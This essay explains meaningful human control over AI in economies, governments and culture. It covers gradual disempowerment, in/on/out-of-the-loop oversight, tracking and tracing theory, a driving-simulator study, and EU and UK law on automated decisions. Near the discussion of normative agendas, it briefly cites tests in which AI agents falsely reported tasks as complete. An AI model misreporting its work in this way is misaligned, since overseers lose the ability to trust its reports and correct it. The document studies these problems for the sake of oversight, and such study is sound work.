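# Meaningful human control and participation in the economy, government and culture as AI grows more capable

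## How people steer markets, states and culture

Meaningful human control is a standard for judging whether the people formally in charge of a machine, or of an institution that relies on machines, actually direct what it does. The phrase first became common in arguments about autonomous weapons. It now matters in ordinary life too, because AI systems assess claims, rank job applicants, place orders and compose songs. In each case, a person can keep the title, the login and the power to sign even though the results would be the same without them. Two related terms are meaningful human involvement, which lawyers use for a person's part in a particular decision, and influence, which is how much an outcome would have changed if people had chosen differently. All three terms concern power that people in market economies and modern states have long had, much of it without having to think about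 it.

### Explicit and implicit steering

People direct large social systems partly through deliberate acts such as voting, buying, striking or regulating, which is called explicit steering. They also influence these systems, often without intending to, because the systems need their work, taxes, compliance or attention. This is called implicit steering. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) draws this distinction to argue that people could lose influence over society's main systems through many small steps of AI adoption, without a takeover.

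A boycott is the clearest example of people explicitly steering the economy. Customers stop buying a company's shoes because of conditions in its factories, and they intend its managers to notice. Strikes, donations and the choice to work in one industry rather than another are also explicit. People can have influence without organising anything, too. If a technician is one of only four people in her region who can keep a dairy's bottling line running, her employer pays her well, repairs the ventilation when she complains and hesitates to move the plant, because the dairy cannot run without her. Across a whole economy, firms' need for workers and customers gives people a lot of influence. Kulveit and colleagues note that consumer spending makes up about 70% of US national output, and that pay for labour has stayed near 60% of output for over a century. Households get money mostly because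 their members do useful work, and firms then produce what households will pay for, such as coffee, without anyone ordering them to.

Citizens influence government explicitly by voting and implicitly by paying taxes. A government that taxes the earnings of millions of people loses revenue when they fall ill, emigrate or stop declaring their income, so ministers have reasons to look after them that do not depend on the next election. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Jan Kulveit says that states need citizens "because we pay taxes and we fight for the states in the military". His paper, following the historian Charles Tilly, attributes inclusive institutions partly to this reliance, because rulers who wanted an educated workforce and a motivated army had reason to build schools and extend political rights. Citizens have this implicit influence even in autocracies,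 where votes count for little, because rulers there still need a degree of acquiescence.

A critic who pans a novel steers culture explicitly, as does a teacher who puts it on the syllabus. Readers steer it implicitly by reading the book and telling friends about it, or by giving up on it partway through. Borrowing from evolutionary theory, Kulveit and colleagues treat songs, recipes, beliefs and customs as variants that survive only if people adopt them and pass them on. They infer that this roughly limited how harmful a custom could become, because customs that ruined the communities practising them tended to disappear with those communities.

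Explicit steering often gets its force from implicit steering. A boycott hurts only a company that needs its customers' money, and a strike hurts only an employer who cannot run the plant without the strikers. Even an election result depends on officials, soldiers and taxpayers going along with it. None of this guarantees decent outcomes. Being needed helps most those who are hard to replace, and demand can sustain terrible things, such as human trafficking, which Kulveit and colleagues mention. They also claim that implicit steering matters more than explicit steering in the economy. This is plausible but hard to test because, as they note, nobody has yet seen an economy or a state that runs without people.

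### What delegation to AI changes

Delegation means handing a task or decision to an AI system, with or without later review. For centuries, machines have taken over tasks, but usually narrow ones. Looms wove cloth and calculators did arithmetic, but people still decided what cloth to order and which sums to do. People whose tasks were automated could often move into making those decisions. Kulveit and colleagues, following the economists Anton Korinek and Joseph Stiglitz, argue that AI differs because it may compete with people across nearly all cognitive work, including deciding when and how to apply a calculation. They see a similar difference in culture. The printing press and the video camera spread or recorded what people made, whereas a generative AI model produces the song or essay itself from a short written prompt. Even a system that only assists a writer shapes the result by suggesting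 phrasings.

A merchant who bought a power loom needed fewer weavers but still chose his own yarn. If he also delegates the purchasing to AI, he gives up many deliberate choices and no longer needs the buyer who used to make them, so explicit and implicit steering both shrink. How far they shrink depends on the terms, such as whether he caps the size of orders, reads a sample every week or keeps a right to cancel. The contrast with older technology is also a little less sharp than it sounds, because software was already handling some trading, logistics and product recommendation, and the claim about nearly all cognitive work is still partly a forecast.

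How much AI systems can do unsupervised varies widely with the work. *Research acceleration* (2026), a report by ChatGPT's developer, OpenAI, on its own researchers, estimated that its AI agents (programs that carry out a job over many steps) had a 46% success rate in October 2026 on tasks that take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. The company cautioned that some of the rise may come from changes in which tasks the researchers delegate, according to Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la mitad de las tareas* (2026). In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis announced GDPx, a test of long, realistic jobs in fields such as finance, law and chip design. The best agent completed 12% of the tasks, though safety filters lowered some scores, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*.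 The two results are compatible because OpenAI's staff choose which tasks to give their agents, while agents taking a test have to attempt the tasks it sets. AI systems also remain weak at judgement. When METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, had models design new evaluations, its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

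### In, on and out of the loop

Engineers, soldiers and lawyers use the image of a loop to describe a person's place in an automated process. A human in the loop must approve each action before it happens. A human on the loop watches a process that runs by itself and can step in. People are out of the loop if nobody approves or watches. *The End of the Loop* (DiNapoli, 2026), an article on the US Department of Defense, uses the terms in roughly this way. It cites an early military version from Human Rights Watch, which in 2012 defined human-in-the-loop weapons as robots that select targets and deliver force only on a human command.

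The same scheme applies to a bank's outgoing payments. A clerk in the loop must release each payment before it goes out, while a clerk on the loop can stop a payment that would otherwise go out automatically. The labels mostly describe what happens if the clerk does nothing. They don't indicate whether the clerk has the time, information or standing to act.

Lack of time alone can prevent a person assigned to oversee an automated system from controlling it in practice. Carnegie Council's *Seven Myths of Using the Term “Human on the Loop”* warns that the speed of information and decisions will often make a suitable intervention impossible, and that a remote overseer also has to cope with network delays and missing information. The law review article *Humans in the Loop* (2023) calls the usual definition of “human in the loop” misleading, because people in automated systems may have many different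 roles, each with its own demands. It advises policymakers to stop adding humans to the loop carelessly and to regulate the person and machine as a whole system.

### Three cases

A caseworker in a benefits office signs off an AI system's recommendation on each claim. For one claim, the system compares the claimant's declared income with bank records and recommends refusal, with a two-line explanation. No decision goes out until the caseworker clicks, so she is in the loop. On Monday she opens the file, sees that the undeclared money was a one-off insurance payment, and overrides the system by granting the claim. On Friday sixty claims are waiting, her supervisor wants written reasons only when she disagrees with the system, and she clicks through all sixty. The office's records show her signature on every decision from both days.

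The caseworker had the same legal authority on Friday as on Monday, but she had less time and it was harder for her to disagree. CBS News reports that some researchers fear people who use AI will become thoughtless "approvers", and her Friday is what that would look like. Yet sixty approvals in a row do not prove that anything went wrong, because a careful caseworker with enough time would also have approved all sixty recommendations if they were sound.

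The second case is a manufacturer of hand tools that runs two AI agents. One asks suppliers for quotations, compares them and places orders below a set amount. The other reads job applications and passes ten out of four hundred to the head of personnel. The managing director is on the loop because she wrote the targets, gets a daily summary and can halt either agent. The head of personnel is in the loop because nobody gets a job without his approval. But he never sees the other 390 applications, so if the agent has screened out everyone with a gap in their employment history, he will not discover it by reading the ten more carefully. The director may hear that the agent has dropped a supplier only after that supplier has laid off its staff.

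Competition can also narrow a manager's choices. CBS News imagines a hammer company whose chief executive has known his workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss anyone. His competitor buys robots, most customers want the cheapest hammer, and he automates. He has full authority over the decision but may have little real choice. Through their purchases, customers also steer the firm towards doing without workers.

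A musician asks a generative system for a slow song with brushed drums and a late chorus, gets twenty versions and releases one. Nothing reaches the public unless she chooses it, but a listener cannot tell from the recording how carefully she chose. She may have had a particular sound in mind, spent a week rewriting the prompt and rejected nineteen versions for reasons she could state. She may also have taken the third version because it was pleasant and it was late. No rule makes one version correct, so nobody can check her choice against an answer the way an auditor might check the caseworker's. Even if she is demanding, she picks from a range that she only partly set.

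### Control over what, by whom, and to what effect

All of these people are present, but each could have a great deal of influence or hardly any. To call their control meaningful, one has to specify what they control. The caseworker decides individual claims, but someone else chose the threshold at which the system recommends refusal, and that choice may decide more claims in a week than she will in a year. The managing director has considerable power because she can switch an agent off, but that is little help if she needs to notice a single bad rule among hundreds.

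It also matters who has control. A caseworker's discretion does little for a claimant who has no way to reach her and explain the insurance payment. The tool manufacturer could be under its director's control while its applicants and suppliers have no say. The Carnegie Council objects that the "human" in phrases like "meaningful human control" usually means a fairly narrow type of person who doesn't represent humanity as a whole. This objection applies to offices and factories as much as to armies.

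The remaining test is effect, or whether the claim, the order or the song would have come out differently if the person had chosen differently. This is a good test, but it cannot be the only one, because a caseworker who tossed a coin over every recommendation would change plenty of outcomes without having meaningful control. Her choice must also respond to the facts of the claim and reflect an understanding of what the system does. Philosophers have developed these requirements under the names tracking and tracing.

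## Meaningful human control as a philosophical standard

Campaigners and diplomats used the phrase "meaningful human control" for several years before anyone had a theory of it. Article 36, a non-governmental organisation, introduced it in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapons. By 2014 it was a central theme of United Nations talks on weapons that select their own targets. Liu and Xu trace this history in *Human-controllable AI* (2025) and add that the phrase still has no universally accepted definition.

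The United States had already chosen different words in a 2012 Defense Department directive, which required weapons to leave commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, explain that American officials avoided "control" because it could suggest that a weapon needs constant human input. The US delegation to the UN's expert group also pointed out that an operator who reflexively presses a button whenever a weapon recommends a strike might control every part of the weapon but exercise little judgement.

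In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018), Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that policymakers and engineers had the principle of meaningful human control but no account of it detailed enough to guide regulation or design. They think being in the loop is not enough. Even someone who makes a large and deliberate contribution may lack meaningful control if she cannot react properly under the circumstances or misjudges what the system can do. They wanted a kind of control that would make it fair to hold a person morally responsible for what the machine does, and they modeled it on work in the philosophy of free will.

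### Guidance control

In 1998 John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza proposed that people are responsible for an action when they have guidance control over it. This requires the mechanism that produced the action, such as deliberation, habit or a craving, to be moderately responsive to reasons. Across a fairly broad range of circumstances, a person acting from that mechanism would recognise a strong reason to act or to hold back, and would act accordingly. Someone with severe agoraphobia may recognise a strong reason to go out and help a neighbour who has collapsed in the street, but be unable to act on it because of her phobia.

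The mechanism must also be the person's own. She must believe, on the basis of evidence, that her decisions affect the world and that others may judge her for those effects. Brainwashing can leave someone able to reason but without this ownership. A person who knowingly settles an important matter by tossing a coin owns the decision and cannot blame the coin. The caseworker who tosses a coin over every claim therefore passes the test of ownership but fails that of responsiveness.

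Fischer and Ravizza are compatibilists, which means they think people can be responsible even if their actions have ordinary causes. This suits a theory about machines, because if responsibility required a special human power to escape causation, any decision made by a machine would fall outside it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven treat the machine as part of the mechanism through which people act. In the benefits office, the mechanism would include the caseworker, the scoring model, the screen where she reads its output and the office's rules.

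### Tracking and tracing

Tracking adapts the requirement of responsiveness to decision-making systems. A system must be demonstrably and verifiably responsive to the human moral reasons relevant in the circumstances, however many layers of software or machinery lie between a person and the final effect. The word "tracking" comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that someone who knows a thing would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. The test for a machine is similarly whether it would have behaved differently, in the right way, if the relevant facts or reasons had been different.

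A record of correct answers cannot show that a system is tracking the right features. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven describe an image classifier that told wolves from huskies without a mistake, but did so by detecting snow in the background, which appeared in most of the wolf photographs. It would have classified a husky in the snow as a wolf.

Tracing adapts the requirement of ownership. The outcome of the system's operations must always be traceable to at least one human along the chain of design and operation. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021) write in *Meaningful human control* that this person needs a proper moral and technical understanding of the system's behaviour, capabilities and possible effects, and must be aware of her role and the responsibility it carries.

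The idea comes from cases like drunk driving. A drunk driver cannot control the car when he crashes, but he chose to drink knowing that he would drive, and his responsibility traces back to that choice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extend this to cases involving several people. A pilot normally defers to the aircraft's collision-avoidance system in a split-second emergency. If he never checked beforehand whether the cockpit's design would allow him to do what he ought to do, he may be responsible for being unable to do it. But he also relies on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if they failed to do their jobs, responsibility traces back to them.

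Both conditions are necessary for meaningful human control. They do not make a system good, because people can fully control a machine that serves bad ends.

### How the conditions come apart

On Monday, the benefits office tracks the relevant reasons in the insurance payment case. The scoring model misclassifies the payment as income, but the caseworker corrects the error, and she would have let the refusal stand if the money had been undeclared wages. On Friday she would have approved the refusal either way, so tracking fails. Tracing may still hold if her supervisor knew that the model misclassifies one-off payments as income and that nobody can check sixty files properly in a day. In that case the supervisor, like the drunk driver, made the choice that mattered earlier. If the supervisor knew neither of these things, and the model's developers did not know how the office was using it,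 tracing fails as well.

The tool manufacturer's purchasing agent could have the opposite defect. Suppose it stops buying from a supplier that forges safety certificates but stays with one whose deliveries are late because of a flood, as the managing director would want. Outside testers have confirmed this pattern over thousands of trial orders. But the engineers, who assembled the agent from other companies' models, cannot explain how it weighs price against safety, and neither can the director. The agent then meets the tracking condition, at least in the situations tested, but not the tracing condition. This arrangement is probably unstable because a firm in which nobody understands the agent will struggle to notice when it stops responding to the right things.

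If the firm's recruitment agent rejects every applicant with a gap in employment, it resembles the wolf classifier, because it responds to the gap and ignores the reason for it. An agent that rejects someone who spent two years nursing a parent is not tracking the reasons of the head of personnel, who would accept that explanation.

The theory is harder to apply to the musician because it concerns moral reasons, and hers are mostly matters of taste. One can still ask whether the released song would have been different if she had wanted something different. It would have been after a week of rewriting prompts, but perhaps not late at night, when she would have accepted any pleasant version. She also has a moral reason not to release another songwriter's melody as her own. If the generator reproduced a melody she had never heard, she would release it unknowingly, so nothing would track that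 reason, however carefully she chose the drums. People can easily trace the release to her, but she may not understand the generator well enough to know that it could copy someone.

### Objections and replies

A system can meet both conditions even if nobody can step in while it runs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this, saying that a system need not track its operator's reasons in all circumstances if it sufficiently tracks the relevant reasons of other people in the chain, such as designers or legislators. Other writers on weapons insist on an operator who decides shortly before each attack. The reply is that such an operator may press the button by reflex, and that a well-designed collision-avoidance system can serve a pilot's reasons better than the pilot could in the half-second available.

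The reply works for emergencies but is weaker for a benefits system that runs for years. Tracking gives some protection here, because the system has to change when the relevant reasons change, which normally means somebody must be able to change it. But people can only test for circumstances they have thought of. A person who can halt the system is also useful when something unforeseen happens, and neither condition guarantees that such a person exists.

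People also disagree about whose reasons count. A minister may want a benefits system to prevent overpayments, while claimants care more about wrongful refusals and caseworkers want room for hardship. The definition requires only that the reasons be human and relevant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven concede that deciding which reasons are relevant is a moral question, and that two people may accept the tracking condition yet disagree about whether a given system meets it. A government could therefore declare its own reasons to be the relevant ones and call the system controlled. Applying the theory can expose that choice, but it doesn't settle who should make it.

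Philosophers also disagree about what a reason is. Veluwenkamp (2022), in *Reasons for Meaningful Human Control*, separates the reasons that move people from the reasons they ought to act on. Suppose Alida takes an umbrella to work because she believes it will rain and wants to stay dry. That belief and desire are her motivating reason. If it will not rain, she has no normative reason to take the umbrella, meaning that no fact counts in favour of taking it. Much of the literature describes tracking in terms of intentions and plans, which are on the motivating side. Veluwenkamp thinks this is a mistake, because an addict also acts on beliefs and desires but lacks the ability to respond to the good reasons she has for stopping. If the appeal of meaningful human control comes from Fischer and Ravizza's account, it has to be about good reasons too.

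This correction creates a difficulty because, on some moral theories, including classical utilitarianism, a good reason for one person is equally a good reason for everyone. If a car slows down because that prevents suffering, it is following a reason that the driver, the designer and the regulator all share, so we cannot tell from its tracking this reason which of them is responsible. Veluwenkamp sees three possible responses. Defenders of the theory could reject such moral theories, which is a lot to give up. They could return to motivating reasons and lose the support of Fischer and Ravizza. Or they could use tracing alone to determine who is responsible, which he finds most plausible.

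Under his version, a machine that always did what people ought to want would satisfy the tracking condition, even if it went against the express wishes of everyone affected. Such a machine might be excellent, but it would be strange to say that people were controlling it. An account of human influence also has to give some weight to what people actually want and decide, even when they are wrong.

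Responsibility can also be spread across so many people that no one seems to be responsible. The tracing condition requires only one suitable person, and a single engineer in another country might qualify. Veluwenkamp distinguishes whether anyone is responsible from whether others can find out who it is. The claimant who has lost her benefit needs to know who is responsible. A department could technically satisfy the tracing condition while sending her from the caseworker to the supervisor to the software company, each of whom knows part of what happened.

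### From conditions to design properties

Engineers cannot build "responsiveness to moral reasons" directly. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues, a group of thirteen researchers that included van den Hoven and Veluwenkamp, therefore brainstormed ways of meeting the two conditions and condensed them into four properties:

1. The people and the AI together have an explicit "moral operational design domain", a description of the situations in which the system ought to operate. Carmakers already specify the roads and weather that an automated car can handle. The moral version adds what it should and should not do there, just as a hammer can injure someone but ought only to drive nails.
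2. The people and the AI have appropriate and compatible representations, for instance of the task and of each other's abilities.
3. A person's responsibility is in proportion to her ability and authority to control the system.
4. Explicit links connect what the AI does to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The caseworker's Friday fails the third property most clearly, because she is fully responsible for sixty decisions and has time to judge perhaps five. This property also restores some of what the original conditions leave out, because it depends on whether the person who will take the blame can do anything.

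The group illustrates the properties with software that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews, using their facial expressions, choice of words and tone of voice. Its developers trained it on the interviews and performance reviews of the employer's current staff. The employer sets the pass mark and hopes to make the workforce more diverse. He might reasonably suspect that the software will favour people who resemble his existing staff, but he gets no explanation of the scores, so he cannot check whether the software's criteria for a good candidate are compatible with his own.

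The group derived these proposed properties from the theory by discussion. Designers can use them as a guide to what to look for, but they include no thresholds, such as the number of claims a caseworker can handle before her responsibility exceeds her ability. Lawyers need such a threshold to judge a particular decision.

### Immediate instructions and wider aims

AI agents pose a further problem because they take many small steps that may each look harmless. Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, imagine the head of a research group who lets an agent manage her correspondence. It sorts messages, drafts replies and declines meetings, handling dozens of items an hour. Approving each one would take up the time she hoped to save, and occasional summaries would be too coarse to protect what she cares about. Each refusal is reasonable on its own,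 perhaps because her calendar is full or the name is unfamiliar. Over a week, though, the agent mostly turns away students who want supervision, because students tend to ask at short notice. She considers mentoring one of her main duties and would have objected if she had seen the pattern.

The agent followed her immediate, or proximal, reasons but not her distal ones, which are the plans, values and duties behind many separate actions. Giulio Mecacci and Santoni de Sio had drawn this distinction for automated cars. A car can brake, merge and give way correctly throughout a trip and still fail to follow the driver's plan to arrive safely rather than quickly.

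A human secretary would pick up such aims from training, office habits and conversation. Baum and colleagues argue that an AI agent has no reliable equivalent, so the person delegating to it must first write the aims down in what they call a normative agenda. The agenda sets out the purposes of the delegation, the limits of the agent's authority, the values and duties it should weigh when no rule applies, and the conditions under which it must hand a matter back. The person then reviews what the agent did, notices what the agenda left out and revises it. To pass the tracking test, the agent's behaviour must change when the agenda does.

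Baum and colleagues answer Veluwenkamp's difficulty by appealing to roles. Confidentiality may be a good reason for everybody, but it is in this agenda because it is a duty of this particular head of group, so the agent is tracking her reasons. If harm follows, she owes the people affected an explanation even if she did nothing wrong. She is open to blame only if she can neither justify nor excuse what happened. If the agent ignored a sound agenda, the company that supplied it has to answer for the harm. Baum and colleagues also deny that one person's responsibility shrinks when others share it. Two parties can both be fully answerable for the same harm, which is a better reply to the problem of many hands than searching for one suitable engineer.

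The tool manufacturer's director could use this approach. If her agenda said that the agent must consult her before dropping a supplier that depends heavily on the firm, she would hear of the decision before the supplier laid off its staff. But she has to think of the rule, or learn it from an early mistake, and she needs time to read the records. Baum and colleagues admit that agendas and inspections could become paperwork that gives only an illusion of control. They also cite tests in which agents reported a task as complete when the underlying system showed that it was not, so she could not rely on the agent's own reports. They conclude that organisations should postpone using a high-risk agent if nobody can make it follow and reveal its agenda well enough.

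Their account covers one person supervising one or more agents. They explicitly leave out cases in which several people share the oversight or an institution does the delegating. The theory fits the head of a research group well, but it does not yet fit a benefits office, where a minister, a supervisor and a caseworker each control something different.

### Drivers in a simulator

Researchers have only begun to measure meaningful human control. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, tested 24 drivers in a simulator with a virtual-reality headset and a motorised steering wheel. The drivers were aged 23 to 36 and came from the student and research community at Delft. The car kept itself at 50 km/h on a two-lane country road, and the drivers had to overtake slower traffic while other vehicles came towards them. In every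 automated trial, the system failed without warning and steered towards a motorcyclist, and the car would crash unless the driver stepped in.

The study compared two ways of sharing steering between a driver and an automated system. Under haptic shared control, both applied force to the wheel continuously, and the driver could feel how the system was steering. Under traded control, the automation steered alone until the driver pushed hard enough, then gave the driver full control, and began to take over again after the driver had eased off for more than a second. Each person drove once manually and four times in each automated mode. After each automated trial, they rated seven statements from 1 to 10, including whether they had sufficient control, whether the vehicle understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers compared these ratings with recorded behaviour,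 such as reaction time, the number of takeovers and how hard the driver and the automation pushed against each other.

Shared control led drivers to react faster, take over more often, steer less forcefully and keep a longer margin before a collision. They also tended to rate their control higher in this mode, although the researchers treat that comparison as exploratory.

Drivers' feelings matched their behaviour poorly. George and colleagues had predicted fifteen links between a rating and a measure of behaviour, and the data confirmed one. The more the driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. A second link was statistically significant but in the opposite direction to the prediction, with drivers who reacted more slowly to the failure reporting more control. One suggestion is that a late reaction requires a bigger correction, which feels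 more like being in charge. The result may also be due to chance. If none of the fifteen links were real and the tests were independent, there would still be roughly a one-in-five probability of at least one result that strong. With only 24 drivers, the study could also easily have missed real links.

Even the confirmed link needs careful interpretation, because the automation followed a fixed, pre-recorded path and did not understand the drivers. They felt understood when that path happened to suit them. George and colleagues say that feeling in control does not show that the conditions for meaningful human control are met.

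Institutions differ from cars in ways that limit what such a study can show about them. A driver feels resistance through the wheel within a fraction of a second, while a caseworker may never learn what happened to a claimant she refused. Everyone agrees that hitting a motorcyclist is wrong, but reasonable people may disagree about a benefits claim. The experiment also left out the manufacturers and regulators who decide how a car behaves, whose counterparts in a benefits office set the threshold for refusal. It measured whether drivers felt responsible but did not test whether anyone could trace a crash to the right person.

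The method is easier to transfer than the numbers. An office could plant files with known errors among the sixty, record how many the caseworker catches, and compare that with how much control she says she has. This would test her position in the system, but not whether the office is tracking the right people's reasons. It would be more informative than a staff survey, because feelings of responsibility seem easy to produce. The researchers had told the drivers that they were responsible, and the drivers rated their responsibility high in both modes, including the one in which they reacted more slowly.

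## Meaningful human involvement as a legal test

Courts and regulators sometimes have to decide whether someone like the caseworker really took part in a refusal, because the claimant's rights can depend on it. Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a benefit has legal effects, so the benefits office has to know whether its refusals are solely automated.

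### Article 22 and the token gesture

Under Article 22, an organisation may automate a significant decision only if this is necessary for a contract with the person, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on the contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their view and contest the result. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own suitable safeguards.

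Human involvement therefore matters both before and after a decision. If someone is meaningfully involved before the decision is made, it is not solely automated and Article 22 does not apply. If the organisation has lawfully automated the decision, someone may still have to review it if the person affected asks.

This gives organisations a reason to put an employee at the end of an automated process and call the result a human decision. EU data protection regulators anticipated this in joint guidelines, quoted by the Dutch regulator, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, in *Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025). Under the guidelines, an organisation cannot escape the article "by fabricating human involvement", and its oversight must be "meaningful, rather than just a token gesture". The reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data.

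The Dutch regulator's document turns these requirements into questions for employers, such as whether reviewers have any information that the algorithm lacks. For example, an algorithm may flag an amount as suspiciously large when a person would recognise that a comma was misplaced. It may mark a warehouse worker as an underperformer for clocking in late on the day of a dentist's appointment. If reviewers cannot take such facts into account, the decision may still be solely automated. The regulator says its questions are not a checklist. It consulted on them in March 2025 and had finished its guidelines by that July, according to Digital Government's *Practical guidelines for algorithmic decision-making* (2025).

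Article 22 can also apply to people the human in the loop never sees, such as the 390 applicants the tool manufacturer's agent screened out. The GDPR's preamble lists online recruiting without any human intervention as an example of a solely automated decision, so those applicants have a good argument that software alone rejected them.

### When a score is the decision

SCHUFA, a German credit agency, calculates how likely consumers are to repay a loan and passes the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman known in the court papers as OQ after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked the agency to give her its data on her and delete the entries she thought were wrong. SCHUFA disclosed her score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also said that its clients made the actual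 decisions.

The EU's Court of Justice did not accept that last point as an answer. In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment, it held that Article 22 applies only to a decision that is based solely on automated processing and has legal or similarly significant effects. It also held that "decision" is broad enough to cover the calculation of a probability. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If a score has such a "determining role", calculating it is itself an automated decision, which is prohibited unless one of the exceptions applies.

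The judges were concerned about a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would not have to explain the score under the rules on automated decisions. The bank would have to explain it but generally couldn't, because it didn't have the information. As a result, a decision can legally count as automated even if a human makes the final one, according to a Dutch senate paper (Eerste Kamer, 2025).

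The judges relied on what usually happened after a low score, and did not ask how long bank staff spent on each file or how well they understood the scores. This is closer to a test of influence than anything in the regulators' guidelines. But the result depends on a factual finding about how lenders behave, as Verfassungsblog (2023), a constitutional law blog, points out. A lender that treated the score as one consideration among several might be in a different position. Frequent agreement alone would not prove reliance, as with the caseworker's sixty approvals, but the German court had also found that banks drew strongly on the score.

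The line is harder to draw when software only selects whom officials will look at. The Dutch regulator advised in October 2024 that public bodies may make such selections without a specific law, under certain conditions. According to a paper of the Dutch lower house, the Tweede Kamer (2025), the selection may lead only to steps such as asking questions or gathering information, and any consequences must wait until a person has meaningfully handled the case. The Dutch tax authority, the Belastingdienst, has acknowledged the regulator's concern that a person did not always meaningfully handle the case after a selection, or that the tax authority could not yet prove that one had.

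If an outside company calculated the benefits office's recommendations, the SCHUFA judgment could make that company responsible for a decision about a claimant, even if the caseworker signed it.

### The Uber and Ola drivers

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal dealt with human review more directly in three linked judgments of 4 April 2023. Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola wanted to know how software had managed, penalised or dismissed them. Four had lost their Uber accounts over alleged fraud. According to WageIndicator's *March 2021*, a summary of the first judgment in the case, Uber said that its risk team closed an account only after two employees had agreed to it. The lower court accepted this as human involvement.

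The appeal judges overturned that finding. According to Fountain Court (2023), a London barristers' chambers, they held that on the facts the reviews were not much more than "a purely symbolic act", so the decisions were solely automated. TaxiPoint, a trade news site, reports that it counted against Uber that staff took the decisions remotely in Kraków, the drivers had no opportunity to be heard, and Uber had not made clear how qualified its reviewers were. Requiring two people to agree did not help Uber, because the court had too little evidence that either could judge whether a driver had committed fraud.

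The court looked at the drivers' cases individually. It found that Uber had wrongly refused the requests of three of the four drivers, but did not find this shown for the fourth, according to *Uber judgment*, a commentary by the law firm BDK Advokati. The three judgments also covered much more than dismissals. Decisions involving rides, prices, driver ratings and fraud probability scores all met the test, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Uber, Ola found to violate drivers' rights*. Each can affect a driver's income, although no manager would normally think of reviewing them one at a time.

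The drivers won a right to information about the logic behind the decisions, which did not by itself give them their jobs back. They had to go back to court to enforce even that right. The drivers' union ADCU, which supported the case, says in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties* that Uber responded to the order by describing only the human review, which the court had already dismissed as symbolic. A judge later ruled that the company had explained nothing about the automated part.

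In 2026, the Dutch regulator imposed a much larger penalty, fining Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers' accounts over suspected fraud or low customer ratings. The French regulator, CNIL, which had received the original complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, describes a "complete absence of human intervention" in *Automated decisions* (2026). Uber will appeal, according to TNW's *Uber is fined 825 million euros over automated driver suspensions*. The fine is less informative about meaningful involvement than the Amsterdam judgments, because the regulator found no reviewers whose work it had to assess.

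### The British rule

Britain kept Article 22 when it left the EU and later replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the Act, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement in the taking of the decision". This puts the term "meaningful", previously used in regulators' guidelines, into statute. Anyone assessing whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the use of software to evaluate a person's characteristics or behaviour.

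The Act also reduced the consequences of failing the test. In the EU, a significant decision made without meaningful human involvement is unlawful unless an exception applies. A British organisation can usually make such a decision if it informs the person and lets her make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter restrictions remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as information about health or religion. Ministers can also specify by regulation when human involvement does or does not count as meaningful. A future government could use this power to give organisations a clear standard, or to approve a weak form of review that a court might have rejected.

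The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK data protection regulator, says in its *Guidance on AI and data protection* that reviewers must weigh and interpret a system's recommendation and consider other factors. They should not apply the recommendation as a matter of routine, and they need real influence over the decision.

Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights wanted stronger safeguards. In its report of 14 September 2026, it wrote that the "mere presence of a 'human in the loop' is not enough" (quoted in Crick, 2026, *Human rights in the loop*). The committee argued that reviewers need enough information and independence to reach an objective view, rather than one simply shaped by the system's output. Crick, a government scientific adviser writing in a personal capacity, adds that reviewers must also have permission and practical power to act on that view in the time available.

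Legal Cheek's *MPs call for new AI law to protect human rights* (2026) reports that the committee was also worried that people may not know AI played any part in a decision about them. A claimant who believes a caseworker studied her file has little reason to ask for human review. The Information Commissioner's Office was less pessimistic about existing law and told the committee that it did not consider AI's challenges to privacy and data protection "insurmountable under the current legislation", according to Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*. The committee's proposals are not law, and Privacy International's *PI seeks to inform inquiry of UK Joint Committee on Human Rights* says the government's deadline to respond passed without any commitments.

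### Oversight as product design

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output and, where appropriate, disregard or override that output or stop the system. The design must also help them stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output despite contrary evidence or to overlook problems the machine fails to flag. A separate article requires organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. High-risk uses include assessing eligibility for public benefits, screening job applicants and scoring consumers' credit.

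Article 14 of the AI Act does not generally require a person to make or approve each decision. An overseer who monitors the system and can intervene might satisfy the Act, while individual benefit refusals remain solely automated under Article 22 of the GDPR. The benefits office has to comply with both laws.

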